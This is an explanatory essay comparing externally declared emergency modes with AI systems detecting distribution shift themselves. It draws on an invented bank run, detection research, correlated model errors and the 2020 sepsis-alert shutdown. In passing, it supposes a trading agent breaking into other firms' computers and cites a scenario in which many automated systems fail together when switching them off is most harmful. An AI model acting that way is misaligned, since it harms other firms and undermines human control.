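# Declared emergency modes and self-detected distribution shift: who should tell an AI system that conditions are abnormal

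## Two ways for an AI system to learn that conditions are abnormal

An AI system learns from past data, and its developers test it mostly on conditions that resemble that data. When a pandemic, a war or a market crash changes the conditions, the system keeps producing output, often with no outward sign that the output no longer fits. The people who run the system can deal with this in two ways. The first is to design the system to detect the change itself, or to attach a monitor that does. The second is to rely on someone outside, such as a regulator or a network operator, to declare conditions abnormal, which puts different rules into force until the declaration ends. Stock exchanges and power grids used such declarations long before modern AI.

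Suppose a thousand banks use the same model to forecast how much cash their customers will withdraw the next day, and its developer trained it on data from ten calm years. One Monday, a rumour about a large lender turns out to be true, and by noon people everywhere are queuing at cash machines. Each bank's copy of the model bases its forecast on the calendar, the season and last week's figures, so it forecasts normal withdrawals for Tuesday. Every copy is working as designed, but all thousand banks order too little cash on the same day.

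The scene is invented, but financial supervisors worry about something similar. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors system-wide financial risk, warned that banks relying on a few underlying models may all react alike to a shock. It also called AI "history-constrained": AI needs time and new data to learn about rare events, so its predictions of them "can be poor or simply non-existent". Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to a speech by Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But the same speech said that only 5% of asset managers give AI even semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. For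 now, most banks would still have a person between the forecast and the cash order.

### What shifts, and what a model can see of it

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tuned on and those it is now used in. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) also describes concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the relation between input and outcome changes.

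The bank run is mostly concept shift, which makes it hard to detect. On Monday morning the calendar and last week's figures look normal, so a monitor that checks only the inputs finds nothing wrong. A monitor could instead compare forecasts with results, but the bank doesn't know Tuesday's withdrawals until Tuesday evening. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that true outcomes are plentiful in training data but usually missing when a deployed model makes its prediction.

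Self-detection means that a model, or a monitor attached to that one model, notices that conditions have changed and acts on it. This can fail even when the model has a way to check. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied that it had not happened. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later because it searched the web. The article concludes that the fault lay in the automated decision about when to search, since ChatGPT could already search the web but the question had not triggered a search. This is a plausible inference, but the companies do not disclose how that decision is made.

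Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, relayed reports that Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google did not. A handful of queries cannot establish an error rate, but these show that products gave different answers on the same morning.

### Declarations and automatic triggers

A declared mode is a set of changed rules that applies to many systems because someone outside them announced it. The declaration can be discretionary or automatic. In a discretionary declaration, a person or body judges the situation at the time. For example, the central bank's governor might hear about the queues at eleven and, by two, tell every bank to stop using the forecasting model. With an automatic trigger, people set a threshold in advance, and the mode starts when events cross it, without anyone exercising judgement at that point. For example, every forecasting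 model might go out of use once withdrawals across all banks reach three times the usual level by noon. IOSCO's *Mechanisms Used By Trading Venues To Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), from the international association of securities regulators, makes this distinction for stock exchanges. It covers mechanisms "triggered automatically" that pause trading "in a pre-defined manner", and leaves aside non-automated measures, such as suspensions during a technical outage.

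An automatic trigger differs from self-detection in what it monitors and whom it binds, although a machine switches modes in both cases. The noon rule is based on withdrawals across the whole banking system, which no single bank's model has access to, and it binds all thousand banks at once. Like self-detection, though, it depends on people having imagined the crisis beforehand. A run by electronic transfer would never trigger the rule, because the people who chose "three times the usual level" set that threshold for cash.

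Whatever triggers it, the switch puts the system into a fallback, a simpler or more cautious way of working. For the banks, this might be a standing order for the largest cash delivery their vaults can hold. A declared mode also needs an exit rule, a condition or expiry date that ends it.

### Crises in the world and crises made by AI

The bank run is an external crisis, an emergency in the world that AI systems have to work through. An AI incident is an emergency caused by an AI system's own behaviour, such as a trading agent breaking into other firms' computers. In a bank run, the forecasting model is facing conditions it can't handle well, and even an unreliable warning from it is useful evidence. In an AI incident, self-detection would depend on the faulty system reporting its own fault, which is hard to count on. Shutting down an AI service outright during an external crisis can do harm,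 because people may need it more than usual, whereas in an AI incident stopping the system is often the goal.

An external crisis can become partly AI-made, for example if a thousand trading systems react alike and all sell into a falling market. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano suggests that an unrecoverable failure of many automated systems at once would most likely begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when switching the systems off would do the most harm. This scenario is speculative, but it is a reason to ask whether any emergency rule written for external crises would still work if the AI systems were part of the trouble.

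### Five questions

We can compare trading halts, pandemic overrides and shutdowns of AI models, which seem to have little in common, by asking the same five questions about each. The answers here are for the invented bank run, in which the central bank's governor declares the emergency.

1. What triggers the switch? Reports of queues, and the governor's judgement that they are serious.
2. Who has the authority? The governor, provided that some law or contract obliges the banks to comply.
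3. What changes? Banks stop using the model's forecasts and order the maximum delivery.
4. How long does it take? Three hours from the first reports to the order, plus whatever each bank needs to carry it out.
5. How does it end? The governor lifts the order, or it lapses after seven days unless she renews it.

Automatic triggers tend to hide the second question, because nobody makes a decision at noon. Somebody still chose the threshold, and somebody can change it.

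### Weighing delay against misses

Self-detection can be fast but can fail, whereas a declaration can be reliable but come late. A small calculation with entirely invented numbers illustrates this tradeoff.

Let a crisis last *T* hours, and let a system that has not switched to its fallback do harm at a steady rate of *h* per hour. Suppose that self-detection is instant when it works and misses the crisis altogether with probability *m*. Its expected harm is then *m* × *h* × *T*: nothing when it works, the full *hT* when it fails. Suppose that a declaration never misses but arrives after *d* hours. Its harm is *h* × *d*. The rate *h* cancels, and the declaration does less harm whenever

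*d* < *m* × *T*.

In a 72-hour crisis with a miss probability *m* of 0.3, a declaration works better than self-detection if it arrives within 21.6 hours. With a better detector, at *m* = 0.05, it must arrive within 3.6 hours. The case for declarations therefore depends on how often models fail to detect abnormal conditions, which experiments can measure.

The two idealisations, instant detection and a declaration that never misses, bias the comparison in opposite directions. In the statistical theory of change detection, a procedure that monitors a stream of data cannot detect a change in the underlying process at once without some trade-off. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which detection lags the change by 60 samples. That delay is one second at 60 samples per second and two months at one sample per day. The bank's model receives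 withdrawal data once a day. If its monitor needs one evening's result, 24 hours, before it can flag a change, the expected harm of self-detection grows to (1 − *m*) × 24 + *m* × 72 hours' worth, and the declarer has 38.4 hours.

Declarers also miss emergencies, since they may lack the information or the nerve to declare one. If they miss one in ten, the limit drops from 21.6 hours to 16.

The assumption that harm accumulates at a steady rate matters even more. When most of the damage happens early, as in a sudden market crash, *T* is effectively just the hours when that damage occurs. If those are the first ten hours, the declaration has to arrive within three hours.

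The discussion so far has not accounted for false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it has occurred. A detector can reach zero delay simply by raising such an alarm. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. A person who declares an emergency faces the same tradeoff between waiting for certainty and acting on the first reports.

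To put this into the formula, add up what false alarms cost each system between one real crisis and the next, in hours of crisis harm. Call the total *A* for self-detection and *B* for declarations. The declaration then does less harm when

*d* < *m* × *T* + *A* − *B*.

If each model raises four needless flags between crises, and each flag does as much harm as half an hour of crisis, then *A* is 2. If the authority makes one needless declaration in the same period, and this does as much harm to every system as 10 hours of crisis because a declared mode takes days to unwind, then *B* is 10. The declarer's limit falls from 21.6 hours to 13.6. False alarms matter more when crises are rarer. If crises come half as often while the yearly number of false alarms stays the same, *A* and *B* both double, and the limit falls to 5.6 hours.

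### Shared blind spots

The formula compares averages for a single system, so it does not capture how failures might be correlated across a thousand banks. With *m* still at 0.3, if each bank's model misses the crisis independently of the others, about 300 of the 1,000 banks remain unaware. The standard deviation is about 14, so more than 350 unaware banks would be very unlikely. If the models share their blind spot completely, there is a 70% chance that every bank notices and a 30% chance that none does. The average is 300 unaware banks in both cases, but the realistic worst case rises from about a third of the banks to all of them.

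The worst case matters because the harm does not simply add up. When 300 banks run out of cash, the other 700 can lend to them, and a supervisor who pooled 700 warning flags from one morning would learn a good deal. When all 1,000 run out, none can lend and none raises a flag. If harm grew with the square of the number of unaware banks, the expected harm from a shared blind spot would be more than three times that from independent misses. Partial overlap is enough to cause trouble, because a correlation of just 0.1 between any two banks' misses makes the standard deviation of the number of unaware banks ten times as large, about 146 instead of 14.

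Organisations end up with the same model for sensible reasons, a situation usually called *monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the standard result, from 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off because its failures happen together.

Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different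 companies and had different designs, which suggests that the problem will not fade as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants on its list. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This applies the thousand-bank arithmetic to real models, and a large part of the errors was still shared even though the firms chose among many models.

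Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, which is closer to the bank's task than exam questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how independent a set of models is.

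There are reasons not to treat these figures as measurements of blind spots in a crisis. None of the tests asked a model to notice that the world had changed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline one assumes for independence and on which models and questions one includes. A baseline of random choice among wrong answers makes excess agreement look larger, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models also do not necessarily behave alike. In simulations for the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that agents trained by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like bank runs, while agents built on language models were less prone to runs and behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

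A declaration is also a shared component. If the governor fails to act, or acts wrongly, all thousand banks are wrong together, which is the same danger a common model poses. If banks use both routes, one whose model misses the crisis still gets the order. On the invented numbers, with a declaration after 21.6 hours, this cuts the expected harm per bank from 21.6 hours' worth to about 6.5, not counting false alarms from either route. But Dung and Mai, writing about layered safeguards in AI alignment, point out that such layers help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. A governor who learns about the run from the banks' own forecasting models would miss it whenever those models do.

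It is hard to establish how far real systems are from either extreme. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, lists dependence on outside AI suppliers and correlations between markets among the weaknesses that are particularly difficult to monitor, partly because little data is available.

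## What experiments show about models noticing change

Researchers have measured how often detectors miss changes and raise false alarms, mostly using photographs and artificial data streams rather than real crises. Detectors usually catch a large, sudden change in a model's inputs. They do much worse on small changes and single unfamiliar inputs, and many detectors often raise false alarms. Language models that can read the news have an advantage over older detectors, but the closest experiments test whether they can forecast events, which is easier to score than whether they notice a crisis.

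### How the detectors work

The detector that needs the least extra computation uses numbers the model already produces. An image classifier computes one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might output 97% cat and 3% dog. The detector takes the highest percentage, the model's confidence, and flags the image if that confidence is below a threshold. It compares the known classes with each other without checking whether the image resembles the training images. Researchers set the threshold using normal data. In benchmarks, they usually pick the value that lets 95% of normal images through, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% before they test the detector on unfamiliar images.

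A model's confidence is more useful if it matches how often the model is right, so engineers often recalibrate it before using it. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out normal data, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, because the training data constrains their answers there. On unfamiliar inputs they disagree more, so averaging their predicted probabilities gives a less confident answer. Engineers also use normal data to set how much disagreement counts as abnormal.

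Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are meant to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Many of them use the network's *features*, the list of numbers it computes just before its final step. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how widely the training examples spread. Researchers also use the term "OOD score" for scores based only on the raw class scores, which work much like confidence.

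A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs, rather than a single one, with a reference batch from normal times. It estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose that half of a bank's withdrawals are normally under €60, and today only 30% are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the amount at which this gap is widest, perhaps 20 percentage points at €60, and converts the gap into a probability. The threshold for raising an alarm is a convention, often 5%, so about one test in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Some drift detectors track the model's error rate instead of its inputs, so they have to wait for the true outcomes.

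### Early results

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising records, then made the test data progressively less like the training data. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities, and replaced categories in the advertising data with random ones. Ideally, a model's confidence would fall along with its accuracy, so users could see it becoming less reliable.

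Every method's confidence estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on normal data and small shifts, but on the shifted advertising data it did worse than leaving the model alone. Ensembles held up best on most measures, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Digit classifiers given images that contained no digits still produced high-confidence answers under most methods. A model can therefore pass its calibration checks in ordinary times and still be badly overconfident in a crisis.

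Drift tests did better when they had enough data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard image collections in various ways and counted how often different tests detected the changes. The best method ran the images through an ordinary classifier and applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the classifier's output probabilities, at the 5% significance level. The table gives this method's detection rate by the size of the shift and the number of new images tested.

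| Shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A bank that tests its daily withdrawal total would need 20 days to collect 20 data points, but if it tested individual withdrawals, it could collect 10,000 in a morning. However, withdrawals from the same morning resemble each other in ways that randomly drawn images do not, a problem Rabanser and colleagues left for future work. Detection also depends on the share of inputs affected. When the researchers altered only 10% of the images, the test detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000.

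A drift test also does not show whether a change matters. In one experiment, the test correctly detected that photographs showed objects from new angles, but the classifier still handled them well. The test also flagged a difference between the original training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless shifts only when someone supplied correct answers for the most unusual examples. This takes far fewer labels than checking every example, but somebody still has to provide them during a crisis.

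### When detection can be learned at all

These experiments leave open whether a better detector could fix the problem. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no training method can work in every situation. They assumed that the method sees only normal examples, since nobody has data on a crisis that hasn't happened. Detection counts as *learnable* for a family of situations if some method, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every situation in the family.

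The main obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could come from either normal or novel conditions. Let α be the share of novel inputs that the detector will meet. Its overall error is

(1 − α) × (false-alarm rate) + α × (miss rate).

A detector can avoid false alarms by never firing, or avoid misses by always firing, but it cannot avoid both if a day of €2 million in withdrawals could be either a busy Friday or the start of a bank run. The best compromise depends on how common runs are, which cannot be learned from a record of normal days. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in such cases.

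Even when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap, a detector may fail to tell them apart, because many different boundaries fit the same normal examples, and each would be right for some kinds of novelty and wrong for others. Standard neural-network detectors can learn to handle every non-overlapping case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

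Detection is learnable in some settings. If the training data can come from only a limited number of normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly the best both on the normal data and against every kind of novelty that might appear alongside that data. Detection is also learnable, under suitable conditions, when a clear gap separates novel inputs from normal ones, as between photographs of animals and images of handwritten digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different detectors for different settings.

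Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also proved that no method can handle every non-overlapping case, even under a looser definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed differ from case to case. But they showed that detection becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between normal and novel data, or if either follows a smooth enough distribution. Their method accepts an input as normal only if it is normal in every situation consistent with the data. With a minimum gap of τ, it accepts any input within a distance τ of a training example and flags the rest.

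The bank run fails the gap condition because each of its Monday-morning inputs looks exactly like an input from any other Monday. But the theorems apply to one input at a time, and a batch contains more information. A monitor with access to a branch's stream of withdrawals can detect that a thousand €300 withdrawals in an hour are abnormal, even though each one is ordinary.

### The wrong question

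Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors don't measure novelty. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which known class to choose, and feature distance measures whether the network's internal description of the input is unusual. Either can be normal for an input from a different distribution than the training data.

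In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', because the network's training had never required it to tell the two apart. Detectors are often scored by AUROC, the probability that they rank a random novel input as more unusual than a random normal one. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 in this experiment, where random guessing would score 0.5.

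The problem persists in larger networks. Across 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average. In a test on text, a model that judged how one sentence relates to another was right 96% of the time on normal data, but the same kinds of detector missed more than nine in ten examples from two other collections. These detectors also raised false alarms on normal photographs that contain several objects, because such photographs lower the model's confidence.

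Li and colleagues also tested the usual fixes. Training a model to be unsure about a set of strange examples helps it detect similar ones, but cut accuracy on distorted images by more than 10%. A very large model trained on internet-scale data still had more than 5% error that no detector based on its features could remove. With ensembles and related methods, the disagreement that signals novelty shrinks as normal data accumulates, and in one experiment detection got worse with more training data. This is compatible with the good results for ensembles in 2019, since a method can outperform others on distorted inputs and still detect novelty poorly.

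The argument is strongest for single inputs and new categories. A crisis is easier to detect because it sends many unusual inputs at once. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs and only 40% of novel ones, roughly the performance that Li and colleagues criticise. In an hour with 1,000 normal inputs, it raises about 50 flags, give or take seven. If a tenth of the inputs become novel, it raises about 85 flags, far outside the normal range. A detector that is weak on individual inputs can therefore be good at detecting a change in the stream, provided that its errors are reasonably independent. However, counting flags doesn't help when novel inputs get the same scores as normal ones. Li and colleagues found this with photographs of striped textures, on which the confidence scores did no better than chance.

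### Newer tests

How well detectors do depends heavily on what the testers count as novel. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its novel images from inside the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, so they look much like the normal ones. The study ran 21 detectors on several image models, and the best combination still missed 64.4% of the novel images at a 5% false-alarm rate. One model that missed an average of 21.2% on other datasets missed 65.0% here. Bad test data can also make detectors look worse. In the same study, the average miss rate on 11 older datasets fell from 22.6% to 12.2% after the datasets were cleaned. Detection is also harder when the test images are distorted as well as novel. Under those conditions in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), six common detection scores missed between 77% and 85% on average.

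Drift detectors have a different weakness, which is false alarms. A test at the 5% level that runs once a day raises about 18 false alarms a year even when nothing is wrong. If it checks 20 unrelated inputs separately, it raises at least one false alarm on about 64% of normal days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran five detectors under conditions resembling continuous use and found that several raised frequent alarms without any drift. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In that study, it cut false alarms substantially but made some of the detectors less sensitive.

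*What Changed?* (2026) tuned detectors until they raised no false alarms on artificial streams with no change, then tested them on streams that did change. Two well-known detectors that track a model's error rate, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change in one standard stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that stream. A newer method, which accumulates evidence against "no change", raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect changes. That is a good result, though real data, such as a bank's, is messier than artificial streams.

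Published detection speeds can make a detector look better than it is. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) averages the delay only over the changes that a detector caught, so a detector that catches one change in ten immediately and misses the other nine gets a perfect delay score. The misses show up only in a separate measure. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set window after the change, so a longer window turns some false alarms into detections.

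*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, used to predict which chronic patients were likely to need hospital care. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test, which gradually changed the results. A monitor on the model's inputs flagged the shift in the middle of that year, and people traced it to the kit. The model didn't rely heavily on that blood test, so little harm was likely. Self-detection worked roughly as designed, but it took months and needed people to interpret the alarm. A slow change in one blood test is also much harder to detect than a pandemic.

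### Language models and events after their training

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and everything that happens later is a kind of distribution shift. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models do worse on text written after the cutoff, and that the effective cutoff varies widely between sources. A model may be up to date on one kind of source and well behind on another, so its stated cutoff is a poor guide to what it knows.

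Models do contain some information about which facts are out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to detect facts that had changed since training. Its AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, with controls to check that it wasn't just reacting to recent dates in the question. This is much higher than the 0.537 in the dog experiment, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. When models with different cutoffs received identical text, the classifier gave opposite results, as it should if it tracks what each model could have known. These findings suggest that developers could build an "I may be out of date" signal into a model. However, an outdated fact is not in itself a sign of a crisis, and an AUROC doesn't determine how often such a signal would raise false alarms.

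Forecasting tests measure whether a model's confidence is justified on events whose outcome it can't have memorised. They mostly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested leading models on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. The models scored between 0.18 and 0.22, about level with the prediction markets, and their probabilities were better calibrated than the markets'. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites typical scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters, though on different questions.

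So language models can be well calibrated about events they haven't seen, whereas the classifiers of 2019 mostly weren't well calibrated on distorted images. Calibration varies by subject and model, however. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics without any news, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did worse on entertainment and technology. Newer models may well do better.

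A well-calibrated model can still fail to notice a crisis. Suppose a crisis occurs on one day in 2,000. A model that forecasts a 1 in 2,000 chance of crisis every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0005, close to the perfect score of zero, but it misses every crisis. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the general point that a low score alone doesn't establish how much a model knows about an individual question. A better test for emergencies would use only rare events and count misses and false alarms separately.

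### Agents that can read the news

The strongest case for self-detection involves agents, meaning language models that can search and act. An agent in the invented bank could read at nine o'clock that a large lender had stopped paying out, connect this with cash demand and increase the cash order before anything in the bank's own data had changed. It could do this even if the bank's ten-year record contained no crisis, because its training text includes accounts of earlier bank runs, pandemics and wars. Nobody would have to set thresholds for cash or electronic transfers in advance.

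This also avoids much of the theoretical difficulty. Fang and colleagues' limits apply to detectors that learn only from normal examples, and an agent has seen descriptions of many abnormal ones. Overlap between normal and abnormal data matters less too, because two Mondays with identical withdrawal figures can have very different headlines. Agents could check every few minutes, at every bank, without waiting for an official to decide. They would also learn of an official declaration within minutes of its publication, even if nobody had built a channel for it.

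This only works if the agent searches for news, and ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture shows that an agent with a search tool doesn't always use it. Operators can fix much of this by scheduling a search every hour. Deciding whether the news amounts to a crisis is harder, because on most days there is alarming news about some bank. Raising the cash order after every such story would be expensive, but waiting for confirmation would lose the advantage of acting early. Someone could also plant a false story, and agents that read it would all make the same mistake at once.

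The nearest experiment is the second stage of *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, which tests how well a model uses relevant news once somebody has asked the right question. Each model received ten news snippets per question. The researchers found these by searching for the question's text in articles from before its creation date, although a few later articles slipped through. A model asked "Will this lender fail by Friday?" already knows what to worry about. On the morning of a crisis, an agent would have an ordinary task, such as ordering cash, that didn't mention the lender. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent would notice the danger. A direct test would hide real and invented emergencies in the news that agents read during routine work, then count how many they noticed and how often they raised false alarms.

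### What a single alarm is worth

Even a detector much better than those in the experiments would be wrong most of the times it fired, because crises are rare. Take one that runs once a day, catches 95% of crisis days and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Suppose again that one day in 2,000 is a crisis day. Over 2,000 days, about five and a half years, the detector produces:

- 0.95 correct alarms on average, from the one crisis day;
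- 19.99 false alarms, from 1% of the 1,999 normal days.

About 4.5% of alarms are correct (0.95 / (0.95 + 19.99)), and perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in nearly six years. Confirming a rate that low for a single detector would take decades of normal operation, and the detector would be out of date long before then.

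The false alarms may be tolerable if the fallback is inexpensive. Ordering extra cash 20 times in five years costs a bank little, but halting all its lending 20 times would be intolerable. In the earlier formula, 20 needless flags instead of four raise *A* from 2 to 10, which cancels the whole cost of the authority's one needless declaration. Even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore loses much of the advantage that self-detection was supposed to have.

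Requiring a second, independent detector of the same quality to agree raises the share of correct alarms from 4.5% to about 82%, but it also raises the share of missed crisis days from 5% to nearly 10%. Counting flags across the thousand banks helps even more. About ten banks would raise a flag on a normal day and about 950 on a crisis day, so a supervisor could hardly confuse the two. Both calculations assume independent errors, and shared blind spots would undo much of the benefit. Counting flags also requires someone who receives them from all the banks and has the authority to act on the total.

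## Spring 2020: hospitals and bank supervisors overrule their models

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital wards and financial markets within weeks, but the models used in them still relied on pre-pandemic patterns and raised more alarms than usual. A Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alarm, and European authorities loosened the link between banks' risk models and the capital that banks must hold. These decisions muted warnings during an emergency, when nobody could be sure the warnings were wrong.

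### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early treatment matters, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for signs of it. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

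Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis model alerts in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose even though patient numbers fell as hospitals cancelled planned operations to make room.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
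|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% and patient numbers fell by 35%. Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from sending home those who were in for planned operations, who are usually less ill. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, must have come from the patients in the hospitals.

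Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the problem because of their workload. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalled that nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable" (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributes the decision to his committee.

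An automatic monitor might have been a week or two faster, depending on what it counted. One week after the first case, the 24 hospitals had 911 alerts a day, within the previous nine weeks' range of 863 to 983, so a monitor on the total would not have detected a change. But the share of patients with an alert was already 10.6%, above its range of 8.5% to 9.6% in those nine weeks. These figures combine 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's numbers would vary more. It is also easier to pick the right quantity to monitor in hindsight.

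The evidence that there were too many alerts is stronger than the evidence that they were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and explain that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is an example of concept shift. Fever had been a fairly good sign of bacterial infection, but suddenly many patients had fevers caused by a virus. Wong and colleagues, who didn't measure the model's accuracy, are more careful. They point out that patients in the first wave were sicker than usual, and more than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

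The model was also weak before the pandemic. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Patients it flagged had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The study found an AUROC of 0.63 for telling sepsis cases from others, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

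Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that each health system has to set its own threshold to balance misses against false alarms, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients in the study whom staff might otherwise have missed. If that figure is right, staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 6,900 hospital stays to find those patients, or 38 stays for each. A hospital with time to spare might accept that ratio, but nurses had much less time in April 2020, so switching off the alerts could have been the right decision even if the model was as accurate as before. Later evidence suggests that the hospital gave up even less than Epic's figure implies. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better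 than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

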